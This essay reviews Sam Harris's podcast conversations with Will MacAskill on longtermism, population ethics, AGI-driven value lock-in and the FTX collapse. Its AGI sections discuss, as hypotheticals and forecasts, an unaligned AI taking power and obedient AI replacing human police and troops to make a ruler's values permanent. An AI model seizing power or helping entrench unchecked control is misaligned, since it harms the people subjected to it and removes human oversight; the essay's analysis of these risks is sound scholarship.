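# Sam Harris and Will MacAskill on longtermism, value lock-in and AGI

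## The case for longtermism that MacAskill brought to Harris in August 2022

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of its defenders belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement devoted to using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible with one's money or time. The Scottish philosopher Will MacAskill helped found the movement. In August 2022 he published a defence of longtermism for general readers and discussed it with the American writer Sam Harris on Harris's podcast, Making Sense. They returned to the subject in April 2024, after a financial scandal had damaged EA, and in March 2026, when advanced AI had become a much nearer prospect.

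### The two men and the episode

Harris has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA (Making Sense host page, 2022). He runs a meditation app, Waking Up. MacAskill taught philosophy at Oxford and in 2009 co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Two years later he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good (The Bookseller, *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations*). Their first episode together, *Being Good and Doing Good* (Making Sense, 2016), covered effective altruism, moral illusions and existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Harris took the 10% pledge after talking to MacAskill, and so did many listeners (Effective Altruism Forum, *Sam Harris*).

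*How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022), episode 292 of Making Sense, runs for two hours and came out on 14 August, two days before MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The podcast publishes a list of the episode's topics, but no full public transcript has come to light, so we know what the two men discussed but not who said what. The arguments below therefore come from the book and from two interviews MacAskill gave around its release, both with public transcripts. Rob Wiblin conducted one, *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022), for 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had co-founded. The physicist Sean Carroll, a more sceptical host, conducted the other, *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future*, for Mindscape.

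### Three premises

In the book, MacAskill argues that future people count morally, that there could be very many of them, and that people alive today can affect how their lives go. Even a critical review, Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run*, calls the first two claims unassailable.

MacAskill's case for counting future people starts with a hiker who drops glass on a trail. The hiker has a reason to pick it up, and that reason is no weaker if the person who will step on it comes by in a hundred years and has not been born yet. MacAskill accepts two of economists' reasons for discounting the future: money invested now earns a return, and an extra pound means less to richer people, as our descendants may well be. But he rejects a "rate of pure time preference", which makes any benefit or harm count for less simply because it comes later. On Mindscape he applied a typical rate of 2%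 a year to a choice between preventing one death in 10,000 years and preventing the genocide of a million people in 11,000 years. Over the extra thousand years, that rate shrinks the value of the later lives by a factor of about 400 million, so the million victims together count for a four-hundredth of the single death. A discount rate that falls over time can avoid this result. MacAskill thinks a declining rate is the right kind to use, but the verdict then depends on how many future people there are.

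MacAskill claims that we owe future people at least what we owe strangers alive today. This doesn't require equal concern for everyone, since he allows that family ties, friendship and gratitude give people extra reasons to look after those around them.

Next Big Idea Club's *Why You Should Care About Future People* reports that 80 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, roughly a million years, and the population stays at its present size. That is about 10,000 future people for each person now alive. In both interviews MacAskill gave the ratio for the same scenario as a thousand to one, which looks like a slip or a deliberate rounding down. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation that spread to other stars could last far longer. MacAskill gives some probability to each of these futures, and some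 to extinction within decades.

The contested claim is that we can affect those lives. MacAskill thinks we can do so by making sure that civilisation survives and by improving the values that guide it, above all by avoiding value lock-in. Value lock-in is an event after which one value system, or a fixed set of them, persists for an extremely long time. He does not include faster economic growth, because he thinks technology will level off some day and growth now only brings that day forward.

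The book compares long-run effects by multiplying three factors, which *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) sets out more formally. Significance is the average value of a state of affairs per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of the resulting value that depends on the act in question, given what would have happened anyway. The book's example is the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo that died out about 12,000 years ago, probably because humans hunted them. The significance of their absence includes the loss of the species itself, the effects on its ecosystem, and the meat and shells that later people went without. Its persistence is as high as possible because extinction is permanent. Its contingency is probably low, because if one band of hunters had spared the last glyptodonts,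 another would have killed them later. To use invented numbers, if their absence removes one unit of value per century for a million years, the total loss is 10,000 units. But if other hunters would have killed them off within 200 years anyway, the actual hunters are responsible for only two of those units.

### Weak and strong longtermism

In public, MacAskill defends weak longtermism, which makes the long-term future one key priority among several, while strong longtermism makes it the most important one. He told 80,000 Hours that he stops at the weak form because he is much more confident of it and because the difference hardly matters in practice while the world spends so little on the long term. He guessed that the world spends 0.1% of its resources this way in that interview and 0.001% of its output in another, so neither number deserves much trust, but he said that a rise to 1% would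 make him very happy. He has gone further in his academic work. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, which he wrote with Greaves and Thornley, argues that in many situations the impact on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do.

Both interviewers raised the point that if the danger in the next century is as large as many in EA believe, ordinary self-interest is enough reason to worry about extinction, without longtermism. MacAskill largely agreed that work to prevent extinction would be worth doing on those grounds alone. But people in EA look for the best use of resources, and he thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best thing for the next century were also the best for the next million years.

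### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Longtermists usually rank options by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This rule is sensible in everyday cases. For example, it can favour amputating a limb over hoping that an infection will not spread, a case taken from the review in The Philosopher. But the rule goes wrong at the extremes. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16 lives. The gamble has an expected value of 10^-12 × 10^16, or 10,000 lives, so the rule favours it even though it will almost certainly save nobody. The same holds at even worse odds if the prize is large enough. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for this tendency to rank a tiny chance of an enormous good above any certain ordinary good.

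Harris's topic list includes problems with expected-value reasoning. Summify's *How Much Does the Future Matter?*, a machine-made summary of the episode and so only weak evidence, mentions a limit on value as one way to avoid them. If the total value of the world cannot rise by more than the worth of 10^14 lives, the gamble is worth at most 10^-12 × 10^14, or 100 lives, which is less than the certain 1,000. Any limit below 10^15 lives gives the same result here.

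A cap on value also fits the common intuition against staking a utopia of 100 trillion people on a coin toss between nothing and three such utopias. MacAskill said on the Mindscape podcast that he strongly shares this intuition. Without a cap, the toss has an expected value of 1.5 utopias, which is better than keeping the one. If value has diminishing returns, and trebling the utopia makes things only 10% better, the toss is worth 0.55 times as much as the existing utopia.

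If total value is capped, the worth of helping someone now depends on how much value exists elsewhere. If past generations, animals and any aliens have already brought the total close to the cap, saving a thousand people adds little or nothing. We would have to know whether the ancient Egyptians had good lives before deciding what to do today, which MacAskill finds absurd. He does not think anyone has a solution. Several of his colleagues have proved impossibility results showing that every theory of tiny probabilities has some consequence that almost nobody can accept.

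MacAskill's practical answer is that longtermism does not depend on tiny probabilities. He put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic this century at about 0.5%, similar to a person's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. People wear seat belts even for a one-mile drive, where he put the risk of death at one in 300 million. One donor or researcher changes the 0.5% very little, but MacAskill replied that we should judge the group's effort as a whole, as we do with a protest movement. Otherwise a campaign could be worthwhile even though every member was wrong to join it. That seems right, but the seat-belt comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. Road death rates are based on counted deaths, while his pandemic figure relies on aggregated forecasts of something that has never happened. Donors need to know how much the work lowers the risk, which is even harder to estimate.

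### Why future people are hard to care about

Carroll suggested that inborn moral intuitions may not be adequate for guiding a technological civilisation, and MacAskill agreed. MacAskill himself thought existential risk was a "crackpot" idea when the philosopher Toby Ord raised it with him in 2009, and he didn't move his own work to it until around 2017. One obstacle he described is that societies learn from repeated failure. Flying is safe because engineers studied the wrecks of many crashed aircraft, but people can't learn in time from a disaster that happens once a century, or only once ever.

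Politics makes the problem worse because, as MacAskill wrote in a newspaper article, future people cannot vote, lobby or run for office. He planned a chapter on institutions that might represent them but dropped it because he found the options "a little bit dismal". Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and MacAskill likes the idea of citizens' assemblies whose members represent their great-great-grandchildren. But he expects special interests to capture any body with real power to speak for future people, who cannot check on it.

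Another way to make the future matter to people now is to show how much they already depend on it. Summify lists the philosopher Samuel Scheffler among the people mentioned in the episode. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines learning that you will live out a normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. He argues that many activities would then lose their point, from cancer research to writing novels, even though your own life would be no shorter. Wiblin raised a similar thought in his interview, and MacAskill agreed, comparing society to a relay race between ancestors and descendants. He traced the idea to a speech in which John Stuart Mill took up the old joke about what posterity has ever done for us, and answered that posterity gives our projects their purpose. This is good evidence that people want humanity to go on. It gives less support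 to longtermism's larger claim, since a few more centuries of successors might be enough to keep most projects worthwhile.

### Why the present is unusual

The book also argues that people alive today have exceptional influence. The world economy barely grew for humanity's first 290,000 years. It grew around 0.1% a year in the agricultural era and has grown faster than 2% a year only in the last hundred years. Its latest doubling took 19 years.

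That pace cannot last. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by about 10^86 (MacAskill said 10^89 on Mindscape, but the argument holds either way). There are roughly 10^67 atoms within 10,000 light years, so each atom would have to support 10^19 times today's world output. Anyone alive before growth slows is therefore living through a rare burst of invention. MacAskill compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are good, but some, such as nuclear fission and the engineering of viruses, bring great dangers with their benefits.

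The arithmetic is sound, but it identifies only a period of up to several thousand years. To single out this century, MacAskill needs the separate claim that particular technologies, above all AI, will arrive soon.

### Objections from population ethics

Extinction would not deprive future people of anything in the ordinary sense, because they would never exist, which raises the question of whether their absence is a loss. Beckstead (2013), a thesis defending the importance of the far future, addresses two of the strongest objections. One is that additional lives have diminishing value. This is the cap again, but here it counts against longtermism, because the size of the future matters much less if the trillionth happy life adds almost nothing. The other is based on person-affecting views, on which an act is good or bad only because of what it does for particular individuals. Theron Pummer's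 *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* offers a recent version, on which we have a reason that can oblige us not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering, but no such reason to create happy ones.

MacAskill replies that nearly everyone agrees it would be wrong to create a child who would live ten years in agony. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, he sees no good reason to deny that a wonderful one counts in favour. On Pummer's view, that inference fails, so the argument will not persuade anyone who already finds the asymmetry between the two cases obvious.

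MacAskill argues that longtermism holds either way, since we can also improve life for whoever does exist. This argument is less secure than he suggests, because a change big enough to redirect a civilisation also changes which couples meet and which children they have. The better future would therefore contain mostly different people from the worse one, and on a strict person-affecting view it would be better for nobody. Pummer's version still supports a duty to prevent futures full of misery, but a duty to turn a decent future into a splendid one is harder to derive from it.

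Adding up everyone's wellbeing brings its own trouble, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten trillion people with blissful lives, at 1,000 units of wellbeing each, come to 10^16 units. A trillion trillion trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, come to 10^35, so the drab world wins. MacAskill showed Carroll how hard this is to escape:

1. Start with the ten trillion at 1,000. Raise them all to 1,001 and add another ten trillion at 998. Everyone who already existed gains, and the newcomers have superb lives.
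2. Level everyone to just above the average, say 999.6. Total wellbeing rises and inequality disappears.
3. Repeat. Each round doubles the population and shaves a little off the average, until an immense number of people have lives barely worth living.

To avoid the conclusion, one must reject one of the steps or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Carroll rejected the step that adds new people. MacAskill's best guess is to accept the conclusion, but because he is unsure, he recommends a compromise between moral theories. The compromise sets a "critical level" of wellbeing, well above that of a life barely worth living, which a new life must exceed to make the world better.

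MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that on views like that compromise, the history of life so far is strongly negative, since most creatures fall below the line. Preventing extinction is then worthwhile only if the future will be much better than the past. He expects it will be, because some people pursue good things for their own sake and hardly anyone pursues bad things that way, but he called the evidence on this question weak.

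### The objection from ignorance

Hyde (2023) doubts that we can steer history at all, and argues that a properly long-term view reduces to absurdity. Wiblin put a practical version of this doubt to MacAskill. A charity that hands out bed nets can find out whether fewer children die of malaria, but someone who tries to improve the year 10,000 never learns the result and may just as easily be doing harm as good. MacAskill called it a great objection.

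His first reply was that everyone is in the same position. Saving a child from malaria also has consequences that last for millennia, and assuming that they cancel out is itself a bold claim about the far future. This reply removes longtermism's special disadvantage only for people who already think that nearly all value is in the future, since others can point out that giving a child a bed net has at least one benefit they can measure.

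He also argued that people who try carefully to bring something about generally make it more likely. If our efforts make no difference on average, we lose nothing by trying, and it would be odd if sincere effort systematically backfired. But he gave the best counterexample himself. Mill and other early utilitarians wanted Britain to leave coal in the ground for later generations, because they badly underestimated the reserves and misunderstood the economics. MacAskill thinks that if they had succeeded, they would have slowed industrialisation and left those generations worse off. He said the argument against longtermism that worries him most is that we could be making the same kind of error, by missing a consideration that would overturn our priorities.

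It pushes him towards what he calls robust effective altruism, which means choosing actions that look good from many points of view, even if none ranks first on a simple calculation. Reducing the risk of war is one example. Clean energy is another, because it saves lives from air pollution, slows climate change and makes poor countries richer. It would also leave coal for survivors to rebuild with if civilisation collapsed, which supports Mill's policy for a different reason.

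## Value lock-in and AGI in the 2022 conversation

MacAskill thinks a change in values today could still matter in the far future because of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed and the beliefs that happen to prevail at that moment shape what comes after. If values keep changing instead, a moral improvement won today may be gone in 500 years.

MacAskill's definition of value lock-in covers both good and bad values, whether a single value system persists or several coexist unchanged. Possible causes in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* include a world government, the first settlers in space, whose laws might bind everyone after them, and a dominant AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) that follows fixed rules. MacAskill worries much less about technical standards. He told 80,000 Hours that he had found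 roughly no convincing cases where a worse technology became locked in, and that anyone who had to type for a million years would take the time to set up the best keyboard. Values are different because people who hold them usually want them to last. Even people with a reasonable moral view have a motive to lock it in, since a worse one might otherwise replace it.

### Confucianism and its rivals

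MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. His main example is China before 221 BC, when rival states were at war and thinkers competed to advise their rulers. The Confucians taught self-cultivation and duty to family and ruler, the Legalists wanted harsh laws and a strong state, and the Daoists distrusted such ambition. The Mohists taught equal concern for everyone, and according to a machine-generated summary of the Making Sense episode, MacAskill mentioned them to Harris as forerunners of EA. But the Mohists did not favor open debate. A Mohist text that MacAskill quotes in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* praises an emperor for unifying moral standards: "What the superior thinks to be right all shall think to be right."

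The Legalists won first, when the state of Qin, which followed their ideas, conquered its rivals in 221 BC. Qin burned books and executed scholars, and it collapsed about 15 years later. For more than a century under the Han dynasty that followed, few Confucians held high office. According to an early chronicle, one of them had to fight a boar after he insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager. MacAskill follows the historian Liang Cai, who counted only six Confucian officials in the half-century reign of Emperor Wu, the ruler usually credited with making Confucianism the state doctrine. Under Emperor Xuan, who came to the throne in 74 BC, twelve reached leading positions in 25 years, about four times the rate. Confucianism later became the philosophy of public life, and the civil service examined candidates on its classics until 1905.

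This is good evidence that court politics and luck can decide which values prevail, and that a doctrine can outlive the dynasty that adopted it. An observer in 220 BC would have expected Legalism to prevail. It is much weaker evidence that values can become permanent. The Qin had a unified state and used violence against rival ideas, and still failed. Confucianism absorbed Daoist and Buddhist ideas over the centuries and eventually lost its official place. MacAskill also chose a doctrine he knew had lasted. He had planned to add statistical studies of how history shapes societies centuries later, but he left them out after critics attacked their methods and a review he commissioned did not reassure him.

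Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) points out that historians also call this era the Warring States period. No empire could impose one doctrine, so anyone who values moral variety should ask which institutions prevent empires, a question Schliesser thinks MacAskill neglects. Independent rival states make lock-in harder, but they can also go to war with each other. This is awkward for MacAskill, who wrote in the book that most of the risk we face comes from hot or cold wars between great powers. Schliesser thinks variety can survive without constant war, for example through free speech and a varied education.

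### Why AGI could make values last

Every social order so far has had to pass its values on to new people, who misunderstand them, reinterpret them or reject them. AGI could remove that step, because a program's goals are data and computers copy data exactly. People can still play Atari's 1977 version of Pong online. An AGI's operators could likewise move it to new hardware as old machines wore out, without changing its goals.

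Rulers die, and their successors often change course, as happened after Stalin and Mao. An AGI that kept carrying out a dead ruler's wishes would prevent this. Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that "there would be no question of the machines dying". Regimes also depend on the people who enforce their rule. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak, strike or change sides. If machines did the work of police, censors and troops, a regime would no longer need people willing to enforce its rule.

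A fast lead could also remove foreign rivals. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose forecasts MacAskill uses, studied AI capable of raising economic growth tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. If one of two equal economies grew at 30% and the other at 3%, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade. MacAskill concedes that economists disagree about whether such growth would happen, since essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold it back. The leader would also have to stop its rivals from stealing or copying the system.

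In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that competently pursue them. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, they claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

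Error correction makes such time spans more plausible than they sound. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each stored copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, and that a computer compares all the copies annually and restores the majority value. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 3 in a million. With 21 copies, it is about 4 in 10^28. A file of ten billion bits, a little over a gigabyte, would have about a 4 in a million chance of containing any error after a trillion years.

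The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a saboteur or a faulty update could change them all at once. Even perfectly stored values might not be followed perfectly, because somebody has to apply them to situations the founders never imagined, as judges do with an old constitution, and their meaning can drift. AGI could reduce this problem by working out what the founders would have wanted, and unaltered copies of the original system could check the later ones. Even so, the order would fail if all the copies shared a flaw, if a disaster destroyed every site, or if it met a stronger outside power. Its rulers might also keep the authority to change it and one day do so.

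People who object that values have always drifted are therefore right about the past, but AGI could remove the main causes of that drift. The objection seems stronger against a lock-in lasting trillions of years than against one lasting ten thousand, which would still be longer than recorded history. Schliesser's own objection is that the passage he quotes assumes something close to world peace. It does, but a state with a large enough lead could get the same result by conquest, which he notes is how most of MacAskill's historical examples of lock-in came about.

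### Obedient AI and unaligned AI

AGI could lock in values in two ways. A government, company or small group might use an obedient AI to make its own values permanent. Or an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might take power for itself.

To illustrate the danger from obedient AI, MacAskill asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine ancient Rome with AGI. Romans kept slaves, watched people kill each other for entertainment and excluded women from politics, and an emperor like Nero or Caligula could have made this last indefinitely. MacAskill thinks we are better than the Romans but still very far from the best moral views, so even well-meaning people could do great damage by locking in their own. For example, AI systems are currently property, and if they become conscious while the law stays the same, most future minds could be slaves.

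MacAskill objects to treating takeover by unaligned AI as just another kind of extinction. Even if the AI killed everyone, it would build its own civilisation, whose moral value would depend on the AI's goals. Many people who work on alignment expect such a civilisation to be close to worthless. He also considers a society of AIs that reason about ethics and stay open to changing their views, which would not be lock-in. He says he feels clueless about whether that society would be better or worse than one tied to human values.

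If people stay in control of AGI, much depends on who they are. MacAskill thinks the most important long-run effect of a nuclear war could be to change who controls AGI. The war might destroy most liberal democracies without causing extinction, and a dictatorship might then develop AGI first.

### The probabilities in the book

In 2022 MacAskill put the chance of AGI within fifty years at "no lower than 10%". The forecasts he cites in What We Owe the Future are mostly higher. Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing AI systems with brains and with evolution. Her best guess was a 50% chance by 2050, or by 2040 on her aggressive assumptions and 2090 on her conservative ones. Tom Davidson, another researcher, put the chance by 2036 at about 8%, compared with 12–17% on Cotra's best guess.

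In an endnote, MacAskill put the chance of unaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%. He gave about 30% to faster-than-exponential economic growth, which would probably require advanced AI, and 35% to stagnation, the outcome he thought most likely. On these numbers, a world transformed by AI that people control was about ten times as likely as takeover, which helps explain why the book discusses lock-in by humans before takeover by AI. Other people in EA thought the risk of takeover was far higher and found this order odd. These estimates are from 2022, and his later timelines are shorter.

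### A morally exploratory world

MacAskill would most like to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. If lock-in is going to happen anyway, he wants the winning values to be open-minded and "morally exploratory" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). He favours free speech, migration, and cities that try out different laws. One of his examples is Shenzhen, a Chinese special economic zone where income per head rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019. He admits that such zones have not, on average, grown faster than the countries around them. Shenzhen shows that a place can find better economic policies by experiment, but it is less clear how anyone would tell that a city had found better values.

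He also hopes that AI systems that only answer questions will arrive before systems that act on their own. The question-answering systems could speed up moral reflection as well as science, so that centuries of argument might take only a decade.

An open contest between ways of life does not automatically favour the best one, because cultures also spread through conquest, migration and high birth rates. The contest needs rules that ensure it is settled by argument, but rules that nobody may ever repeal are themselves locked in. MacAskill accepts this paradox and, according to the summary of the Making Sense episode, suggested locking in a commitment to debate, tolerance and limits on unchecked power. Toby Ord has similarly proposed locking in a commitment to avoid extinction and other terrible outcomes but, for now, little else.

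The proposal is consistent, since a rule about how to change one's mind does not dictate what to conclude. But it isn't neutral, because someone who thinks that salvation depends on obeying scripture gains nothing from permanent free debate and may lose a lot. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because an institution strong enough to stop every attempt at lock-in, forever, would be strong enough to carry one out. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill mixes up different things under the name "value lock-in". Values might stop changing because one power holds them in place, or because competition has eliminated all the other values. Limits on power help against the first danger, but restraining competition may need more central power.

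Schliesser also asks who gave MacAskill's movement the authority to shape humanity's values. When Wiblin raised a milder version of this worry, MacAskill replied that it depends on the method. Abolitionists wrote books and made arguments, which he thinks is no more hostile than correcting a factual mistake. That is a good defence of persuasion, but not of rules that later generations cannot repeal.

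### Would it be good to lock in the truth?

The Making Sense topic list puts value lock-in directly before "the well-being of conscious creatures as the foundation of ethics", which is Harris's own view. The two ideas are in tension, though nothing public shows that Harris and MacAskill tested one against the other. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), Harris argued that moral questions are about well-being and therefore have right and wrong answers, whether or not anyone knows them. If so, it is hard to see what harm locking in the right answers would do.

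MacAskill agrees that some moral views are better than others. He suggests thinking of the correct view as the one you would endorse if you had perfect information and unlimited time to reflect, could experience many kinds of life, and had heard every relevant argument. Nobody is in that position, and a society that locks in its best guess gives up its means of finding out if it was wrong.

Suppose that only the right values lead to a great future and that every other outcome counts as zero. Locking in our present values now is then better only if they are more likely to be right than the right values are to end up in control if we leave the question open. Someone who is 60% sure of their ethics should wait if open inquiry has a 70% chance of success. But that estimate has to include the risk that somebody worse seizes control in the meantime. If that risk lowers the chance of success to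 50%, the same person should lock in now.

MacAskill's own pessimism makes this comparison harder for him. He told 80,000 Hours that one of the strongest arguments against his view is that moral truth may be a "strong attractor". On this argument, people in 10,000 years will surely have excellent chemistry, so perhaps they will have excellent ethics too. He gives it less weight than some other longtermists do, because he knows of many rulers who tried to lock in their ideology but none who took power and then hired philosophers to challenge it. Even the abolition of slavery, which looks like moral convergence, may have been partly luck. The Dutch had arguably the first modern economy, yet their anti-slavery petitions attracted almost no signatures. MacAskill thinks that if history were run a hundred times up to today's level of technology, the number of runs with at least 1% of people enslaved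 would more likely than not be between ten and ninety.

All of this lowers q. To keep favouring delay, MacAskill has to argue that p is even lower. He has some grounds for this, because if even abolition was due to luck, we have probably been unlucky about other things that we haven't noticed.

Harris's account of ethics also leaves open most of what a lock-in would have to settle. It makes well-being the subject of ethics, but it does not determine which creatures are conscious or whether to accept the repugnant conclusion. Harris's moral landscape has many peaks, so quite different ways of life could be equally good, which is a reason not to lock in one of them. His view might support locking in only the principle that well-being matters. Even that would overrule people who think knowledge or complexity is valuable for its own sake, an idea MacAskill finds intuitively plausible. In a later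 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and AIs would look like.

### Whether alignment has to come first

A more practical objection is that worrying about human lock-in is premature. Nobody can use AGI to make their values permanent until they can get it to pursue those values, so alignment should come first.

But success at alignment makes human lock-in possible. A method that gets AI to do what its owner wants works as well for a dictator as for a democracy, and once the method exists, it may be too late to start discussing who should give the orders. Alignment wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that followed orders reliably enough to run a police state for twenty years would give its owners time to fix the remaining faults.

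How to divide effort between alignment and preventing lock-in by humans depends largely on how likely AI takeover is. If the probability is 3%, as MacAskill estimated, lock-in by humans deserves at least as much attention as alignment. MacAskill (2025) later wrote in *Better Futures* about improving the futures in which humanity survives. If the probability is 30%, alignment deserves more attention, though the two problems need somewhat different people. Alignment is mainly technical work, while deciding who may command an obedient AGI is a matter for lawyers, legislators and voters.

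## The FTX collapse and the 2024 conversation

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, three months after Harris and MacAskill's conversation about the far future. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to EA and had made his fortune by following an idea that MacAskill promoted. Harris discussed the collapse with MacAskill in episode 361 of Making Sense, *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (Harris, 2024), which came out on 1 April 2024.

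### From earning to give to prison

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill was promoting it on American campuses in 2012 when he had lunch with Bankman-Fried, a student whose main concern was animals in factory farms. Bankman-Fried later said he had asked some animal charities whether they would rather have his time or his money, and they chose the money. He joined the trading firm Jane Street, where MacAskill thinks he gave away perhaps half his pay. The American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) records that he ran the crypto trading firm Alameda Research from 2017 to 2021 and FTX from 2019. By the end of 2021 FTX was valued at $40 billion, and he was promising to give away nearly everything he owned.

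Harris interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried on Making Sense in December 2021. He recalled in episode 361 that he had noticed none of the arrogance people later described, and that he had known only what Bankman-Fried told him about FTX. In January 2022 MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser on strategy and hiring to the Future Fund, the branch of Bankman-Fried's foundation that worked on existential risk. MacAskill said in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (Greenberg, 2024) that he and Bankman-Fried met one to one about half a dozen times.

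In November 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet alarmed FTX's customers, who rushed to withdraw their deposits. An exchange, unlike a bank, is supposed to keep deposits rather than lend them out, but Alameda had used the money and FTX could not pay. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports losses of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all counts in November 2023. In March 2024, days after Harris and MacAskill recorded their conversation, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Harris said in his introduction to the episode that the sentence seemed too long.

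A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026, along with an order to forfeit $11 billion. He has applied for a presidential pardon, though Grigera Naón (2026) reports that the White House rated his chances as slight. In September he asked the Supreme Court for a new trial, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

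### Cynic, gambler or fool

Harris suggested that Bankman-Fried might have been either a cynic who wanted wealth and fame and used EA as cover, or a sincere altruist who made reckless bets with other people's money because he thought the possible good was worth the risk.

MacAskill rejected both and blamed hubris and carelessness. He relied on *Why They Do It*, a book by Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes that draws on interviews with well-known white-collar criminals. Soltes argues that they seldom weigh costs against benefits, since many are already successful and have far more to lose than to gain. One of MacAskill's examples is a former head of McKinsey who phoned a friend with inside information 23 seconds after finishing a call with the board of Goldman Sachs. Financial crime also lacks the cues that stop people from punching someone in the face, because the harm comes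 later and falls on strangers.

MacAskill disputed the cynical explanation by pointing out that Bankman-Fried took up these ideas before EA was popular or even had a name. A con man would also have had reason to avoid attention, but Bankman-Fried sought regulation, courted the press and let the financial writer Michael Lewis follow him around. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried sent a journalist messages that many people read as an admission that his ethics had been a pose. Harris did not find them conclusive, and MacAskill thinks they referred to ordinary corporate charity.

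MacAskill's main evidence that FTX's collapse did not come from a calculated gamble is the state of its accounts. In June 2022 FTX's leaders believed that Alameda owed the exchange $16 billion. They then found that a software bug had doubled the figure, and were apparently relieved that the debt was only $8 billion. Banks sometimes had to remind them of forgotten accounts holding hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who planned to gamble with deposits would want to know where the money was, in case customers asked for it back. FTX's leaders also put about $5.5 billion into venture investments that they could not sell quickly, which made a run on the exchange far more dangerous. MacAskill thinks a series of successful bets had convinced Bankman-Fried that he was smarter than everyone else and did not need experienced accountants or risk managers.

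### What the trial record adds

This account plausibly explains how an $8 billion shortfall could arise, but it explains much less about how Bankman-Fried responded. The appeals court found that he publicly reassured customers while spending their money on property, political donations and investments, and that he falsified records to hide the transfers. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at his trial. MacAskill accepts that fraud occurred from June 2022 onwards. He also mentioned an earlier deception, in which FTX advertised an insurance fund whose stated size seems to have come from a random number generator.

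The computer code is harder to attribute to carelessness. Wang, FTX's technology chief, avoided prison partly because he explained the programming "back doors" that let Bankman-Fried loot the exchange, according to Law360's *USA v. BANKMAN-FRIED*. Somebody had to write those back doors on purpose, but the purpose may have changed. A commenter in *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (AnonymousTurtle, 2024), a discussion thread on an EA forum, cites testimony from Wang and Singh that Alameda's special privileges were at first meant to keep trading on FTX running smoothly.

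MacAskill also argued that the fraud made no sense for someone with any goal at all, so nobody could have calculated that it was worthwhile. But a person whose hubris makes him greatly overrate his chances can do the calculation and get the wrong answer. MacAskill's explanation therefore overlaps with Harris's second one more than he acknowledged. A listener in the forum thread similarly argued that a person's attitude to risk can come from his ideas even if he never does a calculation. MacAskill came close to agreeing when he told Greenberg that he worried about Bankman-Fried's general attitude to downsides. He also worried about moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad.

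Harris emphasized that customers were due to get their money back, which he thought set the case apart from Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. The repayments matched what their holdings were worth in November 2022, so people who had deposited bitcoin missed its later rise. The repayments may affect how harshly we judge Bankman-Fried, but not his guilt. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that, under a 2025 Supreme Court decision, a person who lies to obtain someone's property commits fraud even if he intends no loss. The appeals court added that any later rise in the value of what Bankman-Fried bought was irrelevant.

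### The warnings

In 2017 a group at Alameda told Bankman-Fried that he had to leave or they would. They called him reckless and uninterested in management, and said he kept doubling down instead of accepting a lower return. MacAskill told Greenberg that he took no side, although he was mostly in touch with the people who left, and that he now sees the dispute as foreshadowing the collapse. By 2021 leading venture capital firms had backed FTX. Some of the people who had left were trading on it, and one kept most of his life savings there. They told MacAskill that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured.

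Greenberg also raised an allegation that MacAskill had threatened one of them. MacAskill said that he had a tense conversation with this person about something else, and that the person did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

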